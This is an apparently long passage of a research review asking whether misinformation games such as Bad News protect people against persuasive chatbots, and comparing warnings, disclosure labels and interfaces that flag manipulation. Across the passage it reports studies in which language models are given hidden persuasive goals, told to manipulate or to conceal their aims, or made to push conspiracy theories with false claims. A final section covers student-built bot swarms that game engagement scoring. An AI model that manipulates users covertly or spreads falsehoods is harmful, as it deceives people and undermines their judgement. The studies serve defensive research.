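Tailoring made little difference, although many warnings about AI persuasion mention it. Supplying information was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Fitting the argument to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing are psychologically subtler, but both did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. None of the eight strategies was built around a technique from *Bad News*, such as fearmongering. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can persuade people without fearmongering, but not that fearmongering would fail.

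The strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 of a point of additional persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasive effect. The 2026 contest fits this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in a typical AI conversation, and about 12 when they limited the AI to human speed and message length, at which point its lead disappeared. Neither study varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, so some other feature of long, factual replies may explain part of the effect.

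The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of them were more accurate than not, but telling the newer GPT-4o to supply information lowered its share from 78 to 62 percent. The models' persuasiveness did not seem to come from lying. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, more of its claims were false, but it was no more persuasive. In the 2026 study, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

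Falsehoods matter more when a chatbot promotes a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. About a quarter of its main factual claims for the theories were false. Participants still rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as more informative than the one that debunked it, and as no more biased.

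The ordinary GPT-4o was almost as effective at promoting the conspiracy theories, raising belief by 11.9 points. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points. Perhaps true facts support both sides of most policy questions, while few support a false conspiracy theory. If so, being able to spot false claims would help more against conspiracy theories than against policy arguments. *Bad News* has a level on conspiracies, but it teaches how such theories persuade people, not the facts about any particular one.

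The most awkward evidence for the hope that the games will transfer to chatbots comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative cues. They tracked eight such cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning other groups. In the other version, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

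In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one of the eight cues, compared with 8.8 percent of the second version's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and both did better than one-sided information cards. A *Bad News* player might have recognised several of these cues, but more than nine in ten of the second version's replies contained none.

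The cues may matter more on other subjects. The chatbot version told to manipulate was better at switching people from one health supplement to the other, and at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments. Training in manipulation techniques might therefore protect people better against a chatbot selling supplements than against one arguing about policy, though the researchers did not measure how often the cues appeared outside the policy conversations.

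### Why some protection might carry over

Komissarov, who proposes inoculating people against distortion by AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains. It found that inoculation also protects people against arguments the treatment never mentioned, an effect known as umbrella protection. If that applied to these games, players would not need to have practised against streams of factual claims to be protected against them.

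But the meta-analysis was published years before *Bad News*, when inoculation usually meant preparing people to defend a particular belief. Someone who has read a defence of vaccination knows which belief to protect when they hear a new objection. A *Bad News* player who discusses rail fares with a chatbot hasn't been given a belief to defend, and may not have a firm view on the subject.

In the traditional account, inoculated people resist persuasion by arguing back, and a chatbot may make that harder. The AI in the 2026 contest replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate and counter the claims. Readers can take longer over a reply, so a game that taught people to slow down could help even if it never mentioned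 AI.

General suspicion might transfer more easily than skill at spotting manipulation, because a suspicious person doesn't have to recognise a particular trick. If *Bad News* makes players more suspicious, they may doubt whatever a chatbot tells them, and researchers could count that as a success. But those players would also be harder for a chatbot to talk out of a conspiracy theory. Any test of transfer therefore needs to check whether players also doubt a chatbot's accurate claims.

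### A briefing, a drafting exercise and a watchdog

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a manipulator exercise against a live chatbot. In the study, 150 American adults used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. At ten points in these conversations, hidden instructions made the chatbot try one of five kinds of manipulation: flattering the user, favouring one brand, claiming human experiences, introducing a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraging something harmful.

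Participants made a decision after each time the chatbot tried to persuade them. In the trip task, for example, the chatbot praised one hotel as a boutique gem and described the other in a single plain sentence. Choosing the favoured hotel, which cost more and had lower Google ratings, counted as compliance.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no help. Two groups first read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation, and one of these also drafted a manipulative message, an exercise based on the player's role in *Bad News*. The last two groups had no briefing, but an animated dog beside the chat barked and displayed a warning when a separate AI model detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

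| Help | Average compliance | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and drafting a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The comparison that matters most for the manipulator role is between the two briefed groups, which differed only in the drafting exercise. Compliance was 0.7 of a percentage point lower among those who drafted a message. The standard deviations were 19.5 points without drafting and 22.6 with it, which gives the difference a standard error of

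√(19.5²/30 + 22.6²/30) ≈ 5.5 points

Doubling this gives a margin of error of about 11 points, so the data are compatible with anything from drafting lowering compliance by about 12 points to raising it by about 10. The briefing alone was associated with a reduction of 11.7 points, so drafting could have doubled the benefit or cancelled most of it. A result this close to zero gives no reason to think that drafting helped, but it doesn't show that drafting was useless, because the experiment would probably have missed even a worthwhile benefit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of 5 points, the researchers would have needed about 280 people in each group.

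The evidence for the briefing itself is a little better, although neither briefed group differed significantly from the group with no help after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.073 for each). By a rough calculation, the two briefed groups combined showed a reduction of 12 points, with a margin of error of 8. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that some preparation before a conversation may be useful.

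Only the dismissable warnings reduced compliance significantly, but this does not show that they work better than the briefing, since the 6-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance. Requiring a written reply had no detectable extra benefit, and the measured difference was toward more compliance.

### Resisting without noticing

Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 120 of the 150 flagged none of the scripted manipulative messages, and the typical participant in every group flagged nothing. The briefed groups flagged more on average, but the differences among the five groups were not quite statistically significant. People who saw dismissable warnings complied less than the group with no help, but they didn't flag noticeably more messages. They may not have bothered to flag messages that a warning had already pointed out, so their low rate of flagging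 doesn't prove that they noticed nothing.

Other results also showed a gap between spotting manipulation and resisting it. Participants flagged claims of human experience most often, in 14 percent of cases, but went along with the suggestion 73 percent of the time. They flagged flattery in only 4 percent of cases and complied 77 percent of the time.

Participants also took a 20-item test of susceptibility to misinformation after the tasks. Those who did well on it flagged slightly more manipulative messages (a correlation of 0.19) but did not comply detectably less (−0.07). Most trials of the games measure a similar kind of judgement, so a game could improve players' scores without changing what they do when a chatbot recommends a hotel. These results are only correlations, and the sample is too small to rule out a weak link with compliance.

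Compliance is also an imperfect measure of harm. Accepting a reasonable suggestion that comes with a compliment isn't always a mistake, and nobody in the experiment had to pay for the hotel. The dog also barked at about four messages per person that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative, and most of these barks were probably false alarms. If the barking made people reject good advice as well as bad, the compliance rate would not show it, because it covers only the decisions the chatbot was trying to steer.

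A larger experiment suggests that naming manipulation techniques can help when people don't have to identify them themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the chatbot was trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no labels. In an earlier pilot, one user had felt the chatbot "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the labels made it clearer.

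This supports one premise of the games, that people can use knowledge of a technique to resist it. But the interface supplied that knowledge at the right moment and also revealed the hidden aim. A player who meets a chatbot weeks after a game has to remember the technique, notice it and guess the aim without help.

### Playing the part of a model in training

In LLMimic, the tutorial tested in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, players take the part of a language model and go through three stages of training in about 15 minutes. First they predict the next word in example texts, some of which contain stereotypes or manipulation. Then they learn to answer questions by imitating model answers, and produce persuasive messages about losing weight that appeal to logic or to the speaker's credibility. In the last stage they choose between two acceptable replies, as human raters do when they train a model,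 and see how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade.

The persuasive writing is a small part of the tutorial, and it may involve little actual writing, since the tutorial's questions generally ask players to pick the best of several outputs. The player's goal throughout is to do well as a model in training, not to mislead an audience, so LLMimic is closer to a lesson about AI than to *Bad News*.

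The experiment randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then had one of three conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In one, it asked for a donation to Save the Children. In another, it tried to get money for no particular cause, by any means, as a fraudster might. In the third, it helped the person book a hotel in New York and favored certain "featured" hotels. The table shows how many people donated, paid or chose a target hotel.

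| Conversation | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% (54 people) | 69.2% (52 people) |
| Request for money without a cause | 32.4% (34 people) | 26.2% (42 people) |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% (45 people) | 44.7% (47 people) |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjustment for education and for experience with AI and persuasion, among other things, the odds ratio was 0.58. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an odds ratio of 0.58 means that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. That is not the same as lowering the chance by 42 percent. If half the people would otherwise give in, the odds are 1. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 0.58, and the probability becomes

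0.58 / (1 + 0.58) ≈ 0.37

About 37 percent would then give in instead of 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 26 to 49 percent. At 26 percent, the tutorial would be very effective for 15 minutes' work, but at 49 percent it would do almost nothing.

The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Without the adjustments, the overall shares differ by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. By chance, the LLMimic group also had more people who got the request for money without a cause, which was the least successful of the three. This would have made the tutorial look slightly more effective, but the odds ratio was still 0.58 (interval 0.34 to 0.99) when the researchers adjusted for the type of conversation.

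### Good causes and bad ones

LLMimic seems to have made people harder to persuade whether or not the request was for a charitable cause. The share who donated to Save the Children fell by about 7 percentage points, and the share who paid the chatbot when there was no cause fell by about 6. Neither change was statistically significant alone, and the groups were too small to show whether the tutorial worked better against either request. The paper acknowledges that this general resistance could also block helpful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

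The paper also reports signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had used LLMimic gave more on average to the charity than those who had watched the video ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and LLMimic may have affected who refused. For the request with no cause, each group's average also comes from only 11 people.

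Counting refusals as zero avoids the first problem. The average person then gave the charity about $50 after LLMimic and $47 after the video, and gave the chatbot with the dubious request about $11 after LLMimic and $20 after the video. One would hope to see this pattern from better judgement. However, the margin of error on the difference for the dubious request is about $14, which is larger than the difference itself, and participants knew they would not pay any real money.

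LLMimic's players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did, although fewer of them took its advice. This result is hard to interpret. The players may have learned to respect a source without deferring to it, but the hotel conversation is a poor example of persuasion for a good cause, because the chatbot was promoting featured hotels and a customer who ignores a promotion hasn't necessarily lost anything.

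The experiment doesn't show why people became harder to persuade. LLMimic raised people's ratings of their own understanding of AI, but those who rated themselves higher were not detectably harder to persuade. The game also had no clear effect on whether people thought they could recognise when AI was influencing them. The dismissable warnings in *AI Watchdog* likewise changed behaviour without a matching change in what people reported noticing.

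The role-play may not have been necessary. The comparison video covered the history of AI, while LLMimic also told players that models can persuade and mislead. A few sentences of plain text saying so might have had the same effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a brief general warning of this kind. To isolate the effect of the role-play, researchers would have to compare LLMimic with a text or video containing the same lessons.

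### The combination nobody tested

Neither experiment had people play a full manipulator game and then face a persuasive chatbot. The drafting exercise in *AI Watchdog* had no score or simulated audience. It came with a briefing on the tricks the chatbot was about to use, so it provides little evidence about whether protection transfers to unfamiliar tricks. LLMimic had a score, but its players were learning how a model works. Neither experiment included a chatbot that argued about politics with a long series of factual claims, the method that worked best in the 2025 experiments. Both tested people in the same session as the exercise.

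Researchers could randomly assign people to play *Bad News*, play a game in which they oppose the manipulator, or read a short text about the same techniques, and then have a chatbot argue with them. The chatbot would make accurate claims to some participants and misleading claims to others. If a game reduced persuasion equally in both cases, its players would have learned to distrust chatbots. Only a larger reduction for the misleading claims would show that they had become better at judging what a chatbot tells them.

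## Defences that do not ask people to manipulate

*Bad News* takes about 15 minutes to play, and a short warning about chatbots takes about 15 seconds to read. To be worth the extra time, a game has to protect people better than a warning, or for longer, or in places where they wouldn't be shown one. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly. Several recent experiments have measured how well quicker defences work alone, and in some of them a chatbot tried to change people's minds, which never happened in the trials of *Bad News*.

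### A warning before the conversation

Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The warning teaches no techniques and gives no examples, so in McGuire's terms it is a forewarning without refutation.

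In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used facts with some of them and emotional appeals with others. Afterwards they rated several housing policies and chose which of two campaigning charities should get $100. In the other experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if people put more emphasis on traditional family ties. Some of them also learned which side the model would take. The chatbot argued against each participant's view unless they had started near the middle of the scale.

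Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Knowing which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

The effect looks smaller in points. On average the warnings reduced the change in views by 2.06 points out of 100 (interval 0.73 to 3.40), about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which views in the control groups moved. This presumably differs from the percentage result because Orchinik and Rand averaged 32 separate comparisons, which can carry different weights in each calculation. That percentage may overstate the effect, because a control group that moves a lot by chance makes the reduction look both larger and more precise. But 8.42 points may overstate how much the chatbots persuaded people. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time even if nobody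 argues with them, and no warning would prevent that. A true reduction of between a quarter and a half would fit these results.

The warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI, which was 0.83 points out of 100 lower with them than without. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that people did not become suspicious of everything. Both experiments used chatbots that argued for one side, so they did not test whether warned people would also ignore a chatbot that gave balanced information. LLMimic, the 15-minute tutorial, may have made people less willing to give to charity, and a warning could have a similar effect.

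Participants read the warning just before the conversation and rated their views just after it. It is unknown whether a warning read a week earlier would still help. There is some reason to doubt it, since in the booster experiments a video that warned of a threat but explained nothing did little to prolong the effect of an earlier lesson.

### Why labelling text as AI-generated does less

Labelling text as AI-generated, which seems an even easier defence, has not made policy arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74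 points out of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.11 of a point compared with no label, with a margin of error under two points. However, calling the model an "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared a plainer label with a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They told the chatbot to argue from facts and evidence and to hide its goal, using the most persuasive instructions from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

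| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label gave participants almost no new information, because even in the group without one, at least 98 percent knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure included information that is not obvious from a friendly conversation full of facts. It began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", then gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim.

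People who saw the disclosure also reported arguing back more in their heads, as inoculation theory predicts. But they answered that question after rating the policy, so the experiment cannot show that arguing back protected them. Their views still moved by 6.3 points, which fits Velez and colleagues' finding that an openly persuasive chatbot can change people's views.

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but that rule does not cover the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the chatbot's operator reports, so it would have to be binding and open to audit. The general warning needs less cooperation from operators, because whoever displays it doesn't have to know a particular chatbot's purpose.

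Labels can work on other material. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A fake photograph loses its value as evidence when people know a model made it, but an argument about housing may be just as good whoever wrote it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

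### Exposing tactics during the conversation

DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues tested, goes further than a warning by labelling manipulation as it happens. When someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot in their experiment might push them towards risky decisions.

After the chatbot's third reply, users of DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the reply to read more about the tactic and the aim it might serve.

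People with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with DISARM moved 3.3 points. The difference of 12 points has a margin of error of about 4. About 40 percent of users' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives.

The tags matched the chatbot's tactics because the chatbot supplied the tags. Smith and colleagues had it choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. A real manipulator would not reveal its plan, so they also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 replies, and their agreement scores were only 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs even less, scoring 0.01 to 0.11. The warnings in AI Watchdog came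 from an independent detector, but it also reacted to many messages that were not scripted as manipulative.

If two researchers who have studied a list of 17 tactics often disagree about which one a chatbot is using, someone who learned six techniques from a game weeks ago will probably struggle to identify it too.

The experiment lasted one session and had no follow-up. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether the interface would make people reject honest advice.

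### Rehearsing a defence with a chatbot

MindFort is closer to McGuire's original method. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot called Forty, built on GPT-4o, that challenges a well-founded belief and helps the user defend it. The user practises refuting falsehoods without having to spread them. Forty might suggest that daily brushing damages tooth enamel, then ask how the user could check this and encourage them to look for evidence.

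The researchers recruited 65 people and analysed results from 61. Each person worked through four topics: exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They talked to Forty about one topic, read an essay supporting the true belief on another, wrote rebuttals of four misconceptions on a third and did nothing on the fourth. The researchers varied which treatment went with which topic. After each treatment, participants read a misleading five-paragraph essay and rated their certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale.

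| Preparation | Average fall in certainty after the misleading essay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Reading a supportive essay | 1.80 |
| Writing rebuttals | 1.62 |
| Talking to Forty | 0.50 |

The statistical evidence that the chatbot worked best is weaker than its apparent lead suggests. An overall test found no significant difference among the four conditions (p = 0.09). In direct comparisons, the chatbot did significantly better than no preparation, but not significantly better than reading or writing. When Szabó and colleagues adjusted for each person's fall in certainty without preparation, the chatbot outperformed both reading and writing. But in a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, its advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.32 of a point, which could easily be due to chance.

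The averages also depend heavily on which extreme results the researchers removed. Certainty fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and 0.54 with the supportive essay, measured from before the treatment to after the misleading essay. These figures are inconsistent with the falls in the table, probably because the researchers removed outliers separately for each measure. MindFort is a promising design, but this trial does not show that it works better than reading a supportive essay.

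### A written guide to persuasion strategies

People could also learn the techniques that games such as *Bad News* teach by reading about them instead of playing. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted their persuasion strategies into 13 groups. They turned the results into a briefing on how common each group is and which groups tend to appear together. Conspiracy theories, for example, often come with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

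Researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group read the briefing, practised spotting strategies in three claims with feedback, and received a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't prove a claim false. The other four groups each got something different: the briefing and practice alone, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by AI.

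Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The chance that a participant rated a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 percent, which was only just significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 on familiar ones, perhaps because people who lack the facts have to rely more on how a claim is presented. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing might have affected those ratings.

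Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7. On this measure, the playbook did better than *Bad News* did in the Southampton researchers' reanalysis. But it may have put some people off, since 85 percent of those given the strategy briefings finished the experiment, compared with 92 percent of the others. Guo and colleagues tested people only in the same session.

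A game could borrow the reminder. When the researchers gave one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strategy briefing without the reminder, it became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. With the reminder, it judged both kinds better. People showed no such harm when the reminder was missing, but adding it takes a game designer only one sentence.

### Prebunks written by AI

Language models weaken the main objection to defending one belief at a time, which is that nobody could write enough rebuttals. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* how they refined instructions for a model to write short prebunking articles using official information on election security.

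The researchers tested the prebunks on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Each voter read either a prebunk of one of five election rumours or an unrelated article about remote work, then a persuasive article promoting the rumour. The team had adapted the persuasive articles from real Breitbart articles, according to Savat (2026) in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*.

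On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had not read the prebunk and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The benefit was smaller a week later but still statistically significant. Articles that no human had reviewed did about as well as reviewed ones, though people had first refined the instructions for writing them. The prebunks also raised confidence in the national vote count, but that effect was no longer significant after a week.

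The method still requires someone to know the rumour in advance, but a chatbot can choose a new argument in reply to every message. Linegar and colleagues tested their articles only against other articles.

### How the defences compare with a game

| Defence | Time it takes | What researchers measured | Longest delay before a test | What a person needs when someone tries to persuade them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
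| *Bad News* | About 15 minutes | Ratings of posts | Three months | Their memory of the game |
| General warning | Seconds | Political views after a chatbot conversation | None | A notice before the conversation |
| Disclosure of purpose | Seconds | Political views after a chatbot conversation | None | An honest notice about that chatbot |
| DISARM | A short tutorial | Beliefs after a chatbot conversation | None | An interface that can detect the chatbot's tactics |
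| MindFort | About 5 to 10 minutes per topic | Certainty after a misleading essay | None | Their memory of the rebuttals |
| Misinformation playbook | A written briefing and three practice claims | Ratings of true and false claims | None | Their memory of the briefing |
| AI-written prebunk | One short article | Belief in a rumour after a misleading article | One week | Their memory of an article on that rumour |

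The best argument for a game, shown in the last column, is that players can use what they learned anywhere, as long as they remember it. A warning can help only if someone displays it. A campaign that wants to win votes has little reason to warn voters about its own chatbot, and a voter who gets its text messages may never see anyone else's notice. When a warning is displayed, it appears at the right moment and doesn't rely on memory, but people may stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

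Percentage reductions are a poor basis for ranking the defences, because they depend on how far people move without protection. DISARM reduced the shift in belief by 78 percent, and Orchinik and Rand's general and specific warnings together reduced it by 48 percent. Preventing 2 points of change is a 50 percent reduction if the chatbot would otherwise have moved people by 4 points, but only 13 percent if it would have moved them by 15.3. Smith and colleagues offered participants topics on which they had low belief and little confidence, which left room for a large shift.

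The other trials show why ranking defences by percentage reduction would be misleading. MindFort's chatbot reduced the fall in certainty from 2.18 to 0.50, or by 77 percent, which is almost the same as DISARM, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The election prebunks turned a rise of 0.43 into a fall of 0.07, a "reduction" of 116 percent that would rank them first. LLMimic's 42 percent refers to the odds of being persuaded, which is a different quantity.

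Converting everything to standard deviations does not solve the problem. For DISARM, Smith and colleagues divided the effect by how much the changes in belief varied between people, which gives 0.50. For the disclosure of purpose, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got 0.25, which is consistent with dividing by how much people's final views varied. Even with the same divisor, the results would come from different chatbots, topics and kinds of belief.

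### What a fair trial would look like

To compare a game with a warning, researchers would have to use the same chatbot, topics and attitude scale for both. Timing is harder to make fair. A warning tested seconds after people read it will have an advantage over a game they played a month ago, but people may also encounter the two that way in real life. A trial could test the warning both seconds and a month after people read it.

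| Group | First day | A month later, just before talking to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Game | *Bad News* | Nothing |
| Early warning | Warning and *Tetris* | Nothing |
| Late warning | *Tetris* | Warning |
| Game and late warning | *Bad News* | Warning |
| Neither | *Tetris* | Nothing |

Comparing the game with the early warning would show whether the effect of the longer lesson lasts longer. Comparing it with the late warning would show which defence protects people more when each is given the way people would probably encounter it. The group that gets both would show whether the game adds anything once people have a warning in front of them. Each person should have only one conversation, in what looks like an unrelated survey, so that participants do not guess what the researchers hope to find. Some should talk to a chatbot that gives accurate, balanced information, to check whether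 either defence makes people ignore such information.

Such a trial would have to be large. The margin of error in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment implies a standard deviation of about 19.5 points after adjustment for people's initial views. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 points between two groups, researchers would need in each group about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 19.5² / 3² ≈ 660 people

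If 47 percent dropped out over the month, as in the 2025 *Bad News* experiment, researchers would have to recruit about 1,250 people per group. Retention was higher when Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) compared election prebunks in the form of articles and chatbot conversations. Of their 5,432 participants, 4,385 took part in the second wave, one to three weeks later.

The researchers should also follow up everyone they assign to a group, including people who quit the game halfway. More people are likely to drop out of a 15-minute game than a warning, and those who finish the game may be the ones who were already hardest to persuade. The researchers should decide in advance how small a difference would count as a tie, because a tie would favour the warning, which takes far less time.

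## A four-week contest in which students ran AI bots

Capture the Narrative, a contest for Australian university students, gave its players far more practice at manipulation than *Bad News* does. Over four weeks, teams tried to swing an election in a simulated country by building bots that used language models to write social media posts. Alexandra Vassar, Rahat Masood and Hammond Pearce of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) ran the contest and describe it in *On Capturing the Narrative*. They had hoped building bots would teach students to spot them. In surveys, students were no more confident of spotting bots after the contest than before, and reported much less guilt about spreading misinformation.

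*Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) compares the contest to "capture the flag", an exercise in which cybersecurity students break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden "flags". According to a release on Medianet, the contest ran from 19 September to 17 October 2025 and had a first prize of $5,000. The organisers count 108 teams from 18 universities. This is probably the number that registered, since Mackey-Laws puts the number that took part at more than 75.

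### Four thousand simulated voters

In the fictional Republic of Kingston's presidential election, Victor Hawthorne of the left-leaning People's Alliance ran against Marina Castillo of the right-leaning Democratic-Republicans. The organisers assigned teams to the two campaigns alternately, so each candidate had about the same number of teams.

The contest took place on Legit Social, a platform modelled on early Twitter, with a front page for trending posts. Each team could run up to 41 accounts, one operated by a person and 40 by bots. The bots could post, reply, like, repost and follow, but only Kingston's 4,000 simulated citizens could vote.

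Each citizen started with a profile of 40 characteristics, such as age, job, finances, political leaning and opinions on various issues. A program moved the citizen between a few activities, including browsing the feed, reacting to posts, writing posts and reading the news. A language model wrote the citizen's posts. After each interaction, a partly random rule determined whether and how the citizen's opinions or choice of candidate changed. Citizens changed their minds only in response to what they encountered in the simulation.

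Seven other characters had more influence: two journalists, two columnists, both candidates and the outgoing president. The journalists and columnists wrote for Kingston's news sites, partly about what they saw on Legit Social, so a team that caught their attention could also reach citizens through the news.

Kingston's simulated citizens are a much richer audience than the five in *Breaking the News*. But here too, the organisers wrote the rule for when citizens changed their minds, so a tactic that worked in Kingston might not work on real people.

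### How teams earned points

Teams could follow their two scores on a public leaderboard. The story score was meant to measure influence. Whenever a citizen changed their preferred candidate or their opinion on a tracked issue, every team whose posts the citizen had read since their last update got credit. Changes closer to election day counted more. Teams also gained points when their candidate led a weekly poll, or when a journalist or columnist quoted their posts.

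The engagement score counted likes and reposts, with extra weight for posts that reached the trending page, but did not measure whether anyone had changed their mind. A team could produce much of this engagement with its own bots. Pearce told Mackey-Laws that when one bot in a team of 40 posted, the other 39 would like the post within minutes, which was enough to take it to the top of the trending page.

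The organisers blame the engagement score for the flood of posts that followed, but the story score probably encouraged it too. Suppose a citizen reads 20 posts between updates, drawn at random from the feed. A team that writes 1 percent of the feed has an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of reaching the citizen at least once, while a team that writes 5 percent has a 64 percent chance. If the citizen then changes their mind, the team that posts more is far more likely to get credit, even if its posts had nothing to do with the change.

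### From subtle influence to mass posting

Before the contest, 59 students said they had a plan, and 42 of them described it. Some meant to set up a reliable-looking news outlet or a moderate character, win trust, and only then introduce their message. Others meant to fill the feed with hashtags, or to create extremist characters who would make the other side look unreasonable.

Afterwards, 44 students described what they had done. They divided bots into "attractors", which posted, and "boosters", which promoted those posts. They copied whatever was trending and had bots look up relevant material before writing. Seven said they gave up on subtle influence and turned to spam once they saw that the scoring favoured volume.

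According to the paper's summary, most teams put high-volume posting first. Seven of the 44 descriptions are too few to show this, although other teams may also have posted heavily from the start. The total number of posts is better evidence. Players' bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of everything on the platform, or roughly 1,770 for each citizen. If all 108 teams had run 40 bots for 28 days, each bot would have averaged about 58 posts a day.

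Teams also gained reach by posting while their rivals were offline, and some teams promoted each other's posts. Attacks on a candidate drew more engagement than praise. According to Mackey-Laws, most teams avoided open hatred and preferred reasonable-sounding posts with misleading statistics, or accounts that imitated news outlets. Such imitation is the first of the six techniques in *Bad News*. The misleading statistics are closer to the factual style that makes chatbots persuasive.

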